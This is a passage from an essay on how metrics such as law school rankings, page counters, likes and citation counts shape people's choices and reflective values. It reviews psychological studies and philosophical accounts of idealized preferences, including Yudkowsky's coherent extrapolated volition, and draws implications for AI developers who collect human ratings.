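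If cases like hers are common, metrics change what people endorse after reflection as well as what they choose quickly. A developer who collected considered choices instead of quick ones would then still be collecting preferences distorted by metrics, and those preferences would be harder to question because people endorse them.

### Changed choices, reasons and values

Suppose a woman who reads novels for pleasure joins a website that displays how many books she has finished this year, and she starts to pick shorter novels. Her choices have changed, but she may still care about the same things. If she also tells a friend that a 900-page novel is "bad value", her reasons have changed too, though she might drop them as soon as the friend asks whether she enjoyed the last short one. Her values have changed only if, after some thought, she still believes that a good year of reading is one with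 many books in it, even when nobody can see the total and she gains nothing from it.

To show that a metric changed people's reflective values, researchers would have to ask people what they value, randomly assign some of them to encounter the metric, and ask for their considered view months or years later, with the metric out of sight. Most studies have done only part of this. Fieldwork covers years but has no comparison group, while experiments assign the metric at random but seldom last longer than a day.

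### Law school rankings

The most detailed fieldwork is in *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about how the yearly *US News & World Report* rankings affected American law schools. By Nguyen's account of the book, law schools used to pursue different missions. Some trained legal scholars or corporate lawyers, and others served poor or minority communities nearby. Applicants visited, read and asked around, and having to choose among these schools made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. The ranking formula ignores most of these differences and depends mainly on the grades and test scores of incoming students and on how many graduates find jobs.

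A law school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder explain that one school can rise only if another falls, so schools spend heavily on improving their numbers whether or not the spending improves the education. They interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. Most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, according to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*. A dean who hates the ranking but still tries to raise her school's rank is responding to an incentive. Her considered view of legal education may be unchanged, and someone could learn it by asking her in private.

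The applicants were different. Espeland and Sauder found that the ranking dominated online discussions among prospective students. Some applicants cared about rank because employers do, but most seemed to care about it directly. They assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school, and that the best school was the one ranked highest. Nguyen regards this as a clear example of value capture.

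It could also be something milder. *Do Rankings Matter?*, by Sauder and Lancaster, treats rank as a signal of a school's quality and documents its effects on admission decisions. An applicant who reads the list as evidence about teaching is using information, which Nguyen does not count as capture. One way to tell the difference would be to tell her what Sauder says in an Obermann Center article (2013), that a four-place drop is statistical variation and not a change in quality. If she cared about teaching, she should then stop minding whether her school is 20th or 24th. If she still minds, the reason may be that employers will notice. But if she would want the 20th school even if no employer ever saw the list, she values rank for its own sake.

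Online discussions don't include this test, and people who post in them may care more about rankings than those who don't. So there is good evidence that the ranking changed applicants' reasons, but weaker evidence that it changed their values.

Many applicants probably had no settled idea of a good legal education before they saw the ranking, so they have few earlier values to recover by reflecting. The ranking has also changed their options. An applicant who decides after long thought that she wants a school devoted to its local community may find that the nearest one gave up that mission years ago. She may then learn to want what is available, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

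Incentives are a less convincing explanation in another of Nguyen's cases, taken from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report and a clear warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may have wanted the prestige, which is a kind of reward.

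### What a number does to a choice

Experiments can isolate the effect of a number much more cleanly. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants. In most of them, people chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and which to show as words, icons or a bar.

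In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined promoting one of two software engineers. One was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other was more likely to stay with the firm. Participants could see what the words meant in numbers ("almost certain", for instance, meant 95%), so the words and the numbers gave them the same information.

| What appeared as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
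|---|---|
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The first two rows do not differ significantly, so people chose in much the same way whenever both attributes had the same format. When only one attribute was shown as a number, people more often chose the engineer who was better on that attribute.

The effect persisted when it cost people money. Participants hired a worker to answer trivia questions and earned five cents for each correct answer. They saw how each candidate had scored in a maths game and an angles game. When the maths scores were numbers, 66.5% hired the candidate who was better at maths, against 54.5% when the angles scores were numbers. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better, so the second group earned about 6% less. The result was least conclusive in a field version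 that recruited voters through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Only 236 of the intended 1,000 took part, and a shift of similar size fell just short of statistical significance.

Chang and colleagues found that showing an attribute as a number changed how people applied their values when choosing, but they found no sign that it made the attribute seem more important. In a choice between a cheaper restaurant and a closer one, showing price as a number moved choices toward the cheaper restaurant by about 26 percentage points. The researchers asked other participants which attribute mattered more, and 72.4% said cost when they saw cost as a number, compared with 76.4% when they saw travel time as a number.

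Application capture has the same structure, but these people were not captured, because they had not adopted the number as a standard for anything. The effect also appeared within minutes. It seems to come from how easy numbers are to compare. In another experiment, people chose between two plans for a park, one with a larger benefit to the community and one that was more efficient. With scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the larger benefit when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. When the researchers rewrote the same scores as 51/68 and 23/92, the larger benefit was less popular when benefit was the numerical attribute (72.7%) than when efficiency was (78.4%). In a charity experiment, people who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to the effect, while skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

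Comparing options side by side corrects some mistakes of judgement. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Numbers can still influence choices when people compare options, since most of Chang's participants had both options in front of them. The effect also persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds, according to *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*, though ten seconds leaves little time for deliberation.

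Changing the format would expose the influence of numbers on a choice. Someone who sees that she prefers one engineer when advancement is given as a number and the other when it is given in words would find it hard to defend both choices. This matters for anyone who collects considered judgements, because the way information is presented may skew them. For example, if a developer gives raters the number of factual errors in an answer but describes its tone in words, the extra information may distort the judgement it was meant to improve. Chang and colleagues did not study raters, but they found the effect in choices about hiring, donations, hotels and public spending, so there is little reason to expect raters to be different.

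### Working for points

People will pursue a number even when they know it is worthless in itself. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a medium, a token such as a point that people earn for effort and can trade for something they want. In an experiment summarized in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Some students instead earned points, 60 for the short task or 100 for the long one, which they could trade for the same ice creams. More students chose the longer task when points were involved, even though most people liked vanilla better.

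Hsee and colleagues explain that the points gave the longer task an illusion of advantage, because it earned 100 points rather than 60. Nobody's taste in ice cream had changed, and a student could have seen past the illusion by asking herself which flavour she wanted.

Another of Hsee's experiments, from 1999, is less reassuring about reflection. People chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a larger cockroach-shaped one worth two dollars. The cockroach was the choice of 68%, but only 46% expected to enjoy it more. Hsee and his colleagues later used the term lay rationalism for this tendency to discount expected enjoyment and decide on grounds that seem more rational, such as size, price or a technical figure. Someone who takes the cockroach despite expecting to enjoy the heart more is neither rushed nor misinformed. She is choosing what she can justify, so asking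 her to think again may only lead her to explain why the cockroach is the better choice.

In a 2009 paper by Hsee, Yang and others, technical specifications such as a camera's megapixels swayed people's choices even when they could try the products, but had less effect on how much they liked each product. If that holds more widely, a developer might learn more about what raters value by asking how much they like an answer than by asking them to choose between answers.

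### Counting something enjoyable

A metric could also weaken a value. For *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin had 105 students colour in shapes for ten minutes. Half of them saw a running count of the shapes they had finished. They coloured more shapes than the others (8.7 against 6.9), but they used fewer colours, and independent coders judged their drawing less creative. They also enjoyed it less, at 4.6 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale. The difference in enjoyment was not quite significant, but it reappeared in a follow-up with 160 people. In that study the comparison group saw a random letter change after each shape, so distraction does not explain the difference.

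Etkin found the same pattern with walking, even among students who had chosen to wear a pedometer (all but four of those offered one did). In a reading experiment with 310 students, a page counter raised the number of pages read from 13.4 to 16.1. It also lowered enjoyment, unless Etkin had introduced reading as something useful. She attributes the drop to the count drawing attention to output, which makes a pleasure feel like work. The effect should be smaller for people who already think of reading as work.

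In the most relevant experiment for reflective values, 236 American adults read for eight minutes, with or without a page counter, and then for two more minutes without it. In those last two minutes, the people who had seen the counter read 3.75 pages on average and the others read 4.20. The counter seems to have reduced readers' interest in reading rather than given them a lasting goal of finishing pages, since such a goal might have kept up their pace.

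If that effect continued for years, a woman who once loved novels might ask herself whether she enjoys reading and answer, sincerely and after some thought, that she doesn't much. She would be right, but she couldn't tell from her present feelings that the book counter had anything to do with it. No one has shown that this happens. Etkin measured interest minutes after removing the counter, and the difference was less than half a page.

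There are other reasons for caution. Several of Etkin's results are close to the threshold of significance, and the walking data look odd. Etkin analysed the logarithm of the step counts, and converting the averages back gives about 1,100 steps for students with a sealed pedometer and 2,900 for the others. Eleven hundred steps is very little for a student's whole day, so some of the sealed pedometers may have been left in a bag, although nearly everyone said they had worn theirs. This would affect the comparison of steps but not the ratings of enjoyment.

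Across self-tracking research as a whole, however, people who track themselves tend to have slightly higher well-being. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, combined 31 estimates covering 14,578 people and found a correlation of 0.15. The estimates differed widely, and 98% of the variation between them was more than chance would produce. The positive relation was weaker in student samples, and most of Etkin's participants were students. Jain and colleagues also estimated two opposing effects, a direct benefit of 0.56 and a loss of 0.38 from worse body image and lower self-esteem, which leaves a net benefit of 0.18.

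A positive correlation does not show that trackers leave people's values unchanged, though. Someone who has come to judge her days by her step count will be more satisfied on days when it is high. People's values may also influence what they choose to track. In studies with 8,101 participants and data points in all, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found that people prefer to track behaviour they already consider important. People who count their steps may therefore have bought the counter because they already cared about steps.

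### Likes as rewards

Social media offers records that cover years of behaviour. Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms to see whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food in learning experiments. In a simple model of this kind, someone chooses how long to wait, $\tau$, before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, at a cost of $c/\tau$, while waiting means going without likes that would have come in at an average rate $R$, at a cost of $R\tau$. The total cost is smallest when

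$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{c}{R}}$$

so a person whose likes start to arrive four times as fast should wait half as long. The timing of real posts broadly followed this kind of pattern, and an online experiment with 176 people confirmed that likes affected when they posted.

Likes can also affect what people post. Brady and colleagues (2021) examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later. In two experiments with 240 people, participants who received such feedback in a simulated network learned to post more outrage.

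Several motives could produce these changes in behaviour. A user may treat likes as information about what her friends enjoy, respond to them as an incentive, or be captured by them. Neither team asked users, before or after, what they thought a good exchange was. The studies therefore show how strongly a metric can influence behaviour over long periods, but not whether it changed what users would endorse.

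### When thinking about reasons distorts the preference

Reflection can also distort people's judgments when no metric is present. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Some students only rated the jams, while others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams and 0.11 for those who wrote down their reasons first.

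Wilson and Schooler think people often don't know why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to match. Students need not agree with *Consumer Reports*, but a later experiment didn't rely on that comparison. Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over an art print, and were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers telephoned weeks later.

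These experiments suggest that reflection could lead people to give more weight to a metric such as a citation count, because a metric is the easiest kind of reason to give. They are not about metrics themselves, since easily stated reasons are not always numbers.

The finding has limits. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that analysing reasons did little to change the attitudes of people who knew the subject well. The distortion should therefore be worst where people have no settled view, as with many of the contradictory chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. Listing reasons is also only one way of thinking, and it may sometimes help. The workers who rejected padded answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study had to justify each choice in writing, and padding is an easy fault to put into words. In the same line of research as Wilson's, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006)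 made the bolder claim that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no such advantage in a large replication and no reliable support for it in a review of earlier studies.

### Signs that a richer standard survives

People constantly complain about metrics, which they wouldn't do if metrics had fully taken over their values. The law deans complained about the rankings even while chasing a higher rank. In November 2022 Yale Law School, long first in the *US News* ranking, announced that it would stop supplying data for it, and Harvard and several others followed. Yale had less to lose than a school in fortieth place, but its withdrawal is still hard to explain if it cared only about its rank.

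Individuals can also notice when a metric has come to govern their decisions. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen says that he went into philosophy for questions such as why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned of a status ranking of journals and departments, and he became obsessed with moving up it by writing technical papers that bored him. Eventually he realized that he had given up better-paid careers for the love of philosophy and was now writing philosophy he hated. He had been making decisions based on the ranking, but what he found interesting hadn't changed, and boredom was the first sign that something was wrong. The lower enjoyment in Etkin's experiments might be a similar warning.

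People also regret time they have spent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave smartphone users a tool to limit their own future use of apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Many chose to use it, and they spent less time on those apps. Quitting a device is harder to interpret. Someone who takes off her step counter may have realized that it was taking time away from her friends, or she may have found the strap uncomfortable or no longer need the encouragement.

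This evidence shows that many people keep a standard they can use to criticize a metric. It is weak evidence of how many do not, because people who have lost the standard would have nothing to complain about. Even some people who complain are still judging by the metric. A dean who protests that the formula undervalues her school's test scores wants a higher rank and may not object to ranking itself. A complaint from a person or school that is doing well by the metric, as Yale was, is better evidence of an independent standard.

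### What deliberation would detect and what it would ratify

People can detect a metric's influence by deliberating only if they have another standard to judge it by and use it. The students working for points had their taste in ice cream, and Nguyen had his boredom. People whose choices followed the format of a number had views about what mattered, and they would have noticed the inconsistency if they had seen the same facts in another format. In application capture, people still have their own richer description of the value. Developers who want considered judgements therefore have to prompt people to use the other standard as well as give them time, for instance by asking a rater whether she enjoyed reading an answer before asking her to defend her choice.

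People who have no standard left except the metric would endorse it even after deliberation. This is true of wholesale capture almost by definition. It is also likely for an applicant who took her idea of a good school from the ranking before she had one of her own, and for a reader whose interest has faded and who takes that as a plain fact about herself. None of them would be making an error of reasoning. We do not know how many such people there are, because the randomized experiments are too short to produce them and the longer studies did not test for them.

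Comparing people could reveal a metric's influence that a person cannot see in herself. A developer might collect considered judgements from raters who have used a scoring sheet for a year and from others who have never seen it, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random. If, after thinking it over, only the experienced raters favoured answers that restate the question, the sheet would probably be the cause. The developer would still have to decide which group to believe, because a year of practice can teach people to recognize a good answer as well as to count points.

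## Whether idealized preferences avoid the distortion

If using a scoring sheet for a year can change what a rater endorses after careful thought, further thought may not change it back. Some philosophers would instead rely on her idealized preferences, which are what she would want if she had full information and reasoned without error. They hope that a metric that distorts her actual preferences would not affect her idealized ones.

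### What idealization changes and what it keeps

Full-information theories began as accounts of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would make her worse off. A full-information theory therefore bases what is good for her on what she would want if she knew what each option would be like. It still holds that things are good for her because she would want them.

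Richard Brandt gave one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which he defined as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The person calls the facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they bear on the desire. Brandt allowed only information available in the person's own day, and he excluded rewards, other people's prestige and value-laden language so that only the facts would have an effect. Some desires would fade under this treatment, much as a fear of dogs can fade after many meetings with friendly ones.

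In 1986, Peter Railton turned the informed person into an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want it. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. What the adviser wants for the actual Lonnie can differ from what he wants for himself. He has no use for a guidebook, since he knows everything in it, but he may well want the actual Lonnie to read one.

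The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious idealization as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) asks what humanity would wish for under several changes, which he illustrates with a man called Fred:

- **If we knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew this would ask for B.
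- **If we thought faster.** With an extra week to think, someone might drop an elaborate plan for getting a banana and prefer a simple one.
- **If we were more the people we wished we were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan.
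- **If we had grown up farther together.** The AI models people as they argue with and influence one another, since nobody develops alone.

People's extrapolated wishes count only where they are reasonably predictable and agree with one another, and the AI extrapolates them in the way people want it to. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes extrapolating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, understood themselves better, and had better self-control or ability to change themselves.

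| Account | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The facts that the person has vividly in mind | Every desire that those facts do not weaken |
| Railton | Her knowledge, imagination and reasoning | Whatever she still wants for its own sake, and the actual circumstances of the self she advises |
| Yudkowsky | Her knowledge, speed of thought, unwanted traits and further development among other people | The mind she starts with, including her wishes about whom to become |

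None of the three changes her past, so if she has spent years with a metric, the process starts from the person she became during those years.

### The argument that idealization removes capture

The case for expecting idealized preferences to be free of metrics has two premises:

1. Capture rests on ignorance or poor reasoning.
2. Idealization removes ignorance and poor reasoning.

It follows, apparently, that idealized preferences are uncaptured.

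Many examples support the first premise. Law school applicants who attach great importance to a four-place drop may not know that it is statistical noise. The academic who says he values understanding but judges his papers by citations is inconsistent by his own standards, and better reasoning should expose this. Brandt traced mistaken desires to false beliefs, untypical examples, early deprivation and what he called the artificial arousal of desires by a person's culture, as when parents or peers teach someone to prize a thing she has never experienced. The desires that students acquire by absorbing a status ranking in graduate school fit that last description well, and Brandt would expect them to fade as the students came to appreciate what the things they wanted are really like.

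But "rests on" could mean that ignorance caused the capture or that ignorance keeps it going. An applicant may start to care about rank because she wrongly thinks it measures teaching, and still care about it after she learns the truth. *desires based on false beliefs* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, distinguishes conditional from unconditional desires. If a man wants to harm Joe only on condition that some belief about Joe is true, he has no reason to go ahead when the belief is false. If he wants to harm Joe regardless, new information might still extinguish the desire, but only through psychological cause and effect. The post considers the unconditional desire stranger, which seems right for ordinary grudges. But much of Nguyen's worry about metrics is that conditional desires become unconditional.

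### An academic who makes no mistake

Suppose an academic wants as many citations as possible. She used to treat citations as a sign of good work, but she no longer does. She knows that surveys attract more citations than discoveries, that some colleagues cite each other as a favour, and that the paper she has learned most from has eleven citations. She can imagine in detail how she would live if she wrote only about what puzzled her. After years of thought, she still wants citations for their own sake, and she does not wish she wanted something else.

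Brandt's therapy would not change the researcher's desire for citations, because she already has the facts vividly in mind and the desire persists. Railton's adviser would also want her to want citations, unless caring less about them would earn her more. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, thinking faster would help her find better ways to collect them. If she wishes to change her character at all, she wishes to be more single-minded, so becoming the person she wishes she were would strengthen the desire. Growing up farther with other people might weaken it if some of them cared about other things and she listened to them, but a department full of colleagues like her would strengthen it.

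Defenders might reply that nobody could be like this, and that the desire would fade if she grasped the facts vividly enough. This is a psychological prediction that is hard to test. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper discusses Brandt's statement that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". The word "actually" is meant to tie the theory to reality, but Piper objects that the test is still about what would happen in a treatment the person hasn't had. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general doubt. These theories usually assume that facts alone don't dictate what to want for its own sake, so it is unclear why knowing all the facts would settle that question if knowing some of them can't.

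Piper's chapter on Brandt, *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, distinguishes two readings of the therapy. On the "democratic" reading, a desire is rational if it survives the therapy for any reason, even if only because it is hard to change. On the "elite" reading, it must survive because the person recognizes that it is rational. The academic's desire passes on the democratic reading. It might fail on the elite one, but then she needs a standard for rational desires that doesn't come from the therapy, and the metric has already become her standard.

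One could more boldly accept the result: if she knows everything and wants citations wholeheartedly, perhaps citations are what is good for her. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, goes further and argues that even actual desires need no idealizing. In his view, each kind of supposedly defective desire, including ill-informed and artificially aroused ones, either isn't defective or is defective in a way his theory can accommodate. For instance, satisfying a desire to drink from a polluted river can be good in itself but bad overall because it frustrates other desires. On this account, something is wrong with the academic's pursuit of citations only if it frustrates her other desires.

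This defence is consistent, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that idealization removes capture. She counts as captured under Nguyen's definition, which has no exception for informed consent. He compares a captured person's control over her values to people's control over a phone's licence agreement. They really do agree to it, but they have no say in the details. It is less clear whether her preference is also metric-distorted, because she may have no richer values left for it to depart from. A critic who calls it distorted has to appeal to values she used to have, values she would have formed without the metric, or some standard that doesn't depend on her.

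### Desires that fit what is available

Philosophers met the same problem earlier, in cases that didn't involve metrics. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. That fox has a false belief, which tasting a grape would correct. But a fox might instead stop wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, while still knowing they are sweet. Elster was interested in preferences that adapt to a person's options in this way without her noticing, rather than through a deliberate effort to want what she can have.

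More facts about grapes would not help such a fox, but full information also includes facts about the fox itself, which might. A person who learns that she gave up wanting a career in music only because her family ruled it out may start to want it again. But learning this may also change nothing. Plenty of people know that they love their home town only because they grew up there, and this doesn't make them love it less.

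In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes a woman who put up with her husband's abuse and at the time had no idea that it violated her rights. It is hard to say whether she lacked information. If the idea that she has rights counts as information, her idealized self would have it and might refuse to tolerate the abuse. But the idea is partly a judgement about how other people ought to treat her, and Brandt's therapy excludes such judgements so that only facts can change a person's preferences.

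In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Anita Superson argues that informed-desire tests do not exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires. A common example in philosophy is a wife who wears what her husband likes, moves wherever his work takes him and is proud to serve him, though she may know all about the alternatives. Superson proposes adding a requirement inspired by Kant, under which it is irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth to adopt such desires.

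Superson's requirement would exclude the desires of an academic who thinks she matters less than her better-cited colleagues. But another academic could respect herself and everyone else and still want nothing from her work except citations. To exclude that desire, the test would need a further requirement, perhaps that a rational scholar appreciates what scholarship is for. Someone would have to decide what scholarship is for and write that into the test. That may be a good decision, but the result would no longer be an idealization of her preferences alone.

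Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, disputes that these cases count against relying on preferences. She is responding to Serene Khader's charge that preference-based theories oblige us to satisfy preferences which bad circumstances have deformed. Baber replies that the charge misunderstands what these theories mean by a preference. A woman who stays with an abusive husband may be choosing the least bad of her options, and would leave at once if she had somewhere safe to go. Her choice is then weak evidence of what she prefers overall. The same may be true of many academics who chase citations. If they were offered a secure job where nobody counted citations, they might lose interest in the count within a week. This is a reason to expect fewer cases of wholesale capture than behaviour suggests, though it doesn't apply to academics who would turn the job down.

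### Whether there is a single ideal standpoint

The second premise assumes that the idea of a person with full information makes sense. In a 1988 paper on Brandt, David Velleman pointed out that people can represent the same facts in words, pictures or figures, and that each representation may move them differently. Telling the person to picture the facts as vividly as possible doesn't settle which representation to use. Chang and colleagues' experiments give this objection some support, because people's choices shifted when the same information appeared as a number instead of words. An idealized academic who reviewed her possible careers as rows of figures might choose differently from one who watched them as films.

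Knowing what a life is like also seems to require having lived it, and living one life can interfere with knowing another. In a 1994 paper, David Sobel considered an ideal person who samples her possible lives one after another, each changing her and so how the next one strikes her. If the academic begins with the career that brings most citations, her years of slow, uncited work may feel like failure. If she begins with the slow work, counting citations may seem silly. Her final preferences may therefore depend on the order in which she has the same experiences. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but nobody knows how a person would react to that. Some experiences are also available only to people who lack others. For example, someone who has tried a hundred ways of life cannot know firsthand what it is like never to have doubted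 her own. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that fully appreciating a life may require the traits of someone who lives it, and that no single person could combine the traits that all of her possible lives require.

By 2009 Sobel was defending idealization against an objection from David Enoch. Enoch argues that we put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to track. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to improve the watch. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel replies that the purpose of idealizing is to give her an accurate idea of what she is choosing between. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best gets a better test if she cleanses her palate between flavours and varies their order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever comes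 first. We can see that this test is better without knowing the right answer in advance.

I find this a good answer to Enoch's question, but it also limits what idealization can be used for. The tasting procedure corrects mistakes about how each ice cream tastes but doesn't change the taster's liking for sweetness. Idealization would likewise correct the academic's picture of each career but not the standard by which she compares them. The analogy is weaker when it comes to order, because a taster can start again tomorrow with a clean palate, but nobody can start again from before her career.

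Someone also has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith argues that every way of choosing it has problems. If the choice is based on the person's actual attitudes, capture can distort it too. The academic might want a panel of the most cited philosophers to settle her doubts. If the choice is based on her idealized attitudes, the reasoning is circular, and her approval is too easy to get, because a process that brainwashed her into loving citations would also leave her grateful for it. If it is based on neither, it is hard to justify one procedure over another without appealing to further values. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns altruistic readers into egoists. A fully informed person would presumably have read it. She would also have seen every ranking ever published, so full information could expose her to more metrics than any real person sees.

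One reply is that a theory can tolerate some vagueness. Carlsmith allows that a person's possible ideal selves may disagree on a great deal and still agree that certain lives would be a mistake for her. The academic would have a good reason to reconsider if nearly all her ideal selves lost interest in citations, whatever order their experiences came in, but nobody knows whether they would.

Yudkowsky builds in similar caution. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would want, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. If distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he doesn't think an AI should fill our lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Advice we can't understand can therefore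 justify preventing an action long before it justifies taking one. Later in the same paper, he makes these rules about influence an optional part of the starting design.

Yudkowsky's rules for combining people's preferences could still favour metrics. Under these rules, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Metrics give people values that are clear, stable and identical to their neighbours', while someone with rich values may be torn between several things and share her exact mixture with nobody. If the AI didn't first undo the effect of metrics on people's values, a minority captured by metrics could carry disproportionate weight. Yudkowsky does say that humanity's extrapolated wishes might rule out extrapolating some social influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. The influence of rankings could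 be ruled out too, provided that the people whose wishes are extrapolated are not already attached to rankings.

### Learning values by living under them

The theories so far treat a person's values as something that information changes from outside. Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction*, the source of Nguyen's argument that values should fit the person, treats values more like hypotheses. People use their interest or boredom on particular days of living by a goal to judge whether it is worth having in general.

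Nguyen's history with exercise shows how experience can teach people what they value. For his first two decades he avoided most physical activity because he thought exercise meant running miles on a treadmill to burn calories. He then found that distance running calmed him, trail running thrilled him and climbing was a kind of puzzle. If someone had told him this beforehand, he would have had little reason to believe it applied to him. Groups also learn from experience. Over many performances, improvising comedians came to value accepting one another's suggestions, a rule that Nguyen says would be a disaster in analytic philosophy.

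If Millgram is right, the academic may lack evidence even though she has no false beliefs about the world. She has imagined the other career in detail but has never spent a year in it. A defender of idealized preferences could answer that full information includes what that year would be like. The defender then has to explain how anyone gets that information without living through the year, which brings back the problem of order.

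An AI system might try to predict how she would react. From the reports of thousands of academics who changed how they worked, it could forecast that someone like her would be restless for two months and absorbed by the sixth. This would be useful in the way an experienced colleague's advice is. But the forecast is only as good as the reports. If those academics judged their year by how many citations it brought, the system would learn to predict disappointment. People also differ in how they react to such a change, so the forecast may not fit her.

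A detailed simulation could come closer, because it might produce the reaction instead of guessing it from other people's. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, since he wants extrapolation to follow the slow process by which people work out what they care about. To provide Millgram's kind of evidence, the simulated academic would have to be capable of boredom and free to change her mind because of it. If the simulation were built on the assumption that she wants citations above all, she would treat the boredom as a drawback and keep pursuing them. Actual people do the same, as Nguyen did for a time when he chased philosophy's status rankings. The metric may also have made boredom a less reliable signal, as the page counter may have done for Etkin's readers, so that boredom with counting feels like boredom with the work.

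An easier approach is to use a prediction to suggest an experiment, which the person then carries out. An assistant might propose that the academic spend one summer on a question nobody is likely to cite, with her citation page blocked. Her reaction would be a reflective preference based on experience, and nobody would need to model an ideal version of her. However, one summer is a small sample, and she has to agree to try it.

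### When idealization would remove the distortion

Better information removes the distortion when a person wants the metric only because of a false belief about it. An applicant who follows a ranking because she thinks it measures teaching will stop once she learns otherwise, and any of the three idealizations would predict this. Better reasoning is enough in application capture, provided that the procedure makes the person compare her picks with her own description of what she values and treats a mismatch as a reason to change the picks. A procedure that required only consistency could instead rewrite the description to match the picks, and would then count a change from application capture to wholesale capture as an improvement.

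When the metric is the only standard a person has left, more knowledge and better reasoning will make her more effective at pursuing it. Idealization could still free her if it gave her experience of living by other values, among people who held them, and let her revise what she wanted for its own sake in response to interest or boredom. The designer of such a procedure would have to decide that boredom is a good reason to revise those wants, and a person captured by the metric might reject that decision.

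The designer could also idealize an earlier version of her, such as the student who had not yet seen a citation count. That student's values were half-formed and could have developed in many directions, so the result would depend heavily on which experiences came next. At least the metric would not affect the result, unless the procedure introduced her to it. But the academic she became could fairly object that the student no longer represents her.

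## Learning values, norms and reasons instead of preferences

The academic who wants citations would rank careers differently than she would have as a student, and neither ranking would include her reasons. Some researchers think this omission of reasons is the basic fault of learning from preferences, whether revealed, reflective or idealized. They want AI systems to learn what people base their judgments on: their values, their reasons, and the norms they think an assistant should follow.

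### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference, as decision theorists use the word, is only an ordering of two options. It is a "thin" concept because it leaves out what makes one option better. Concepts such as honesty, humour and health are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an explanation is helpful, for example, a rater has to work out what the reader was trying to do and whether the explanation brought them closer to doing it.

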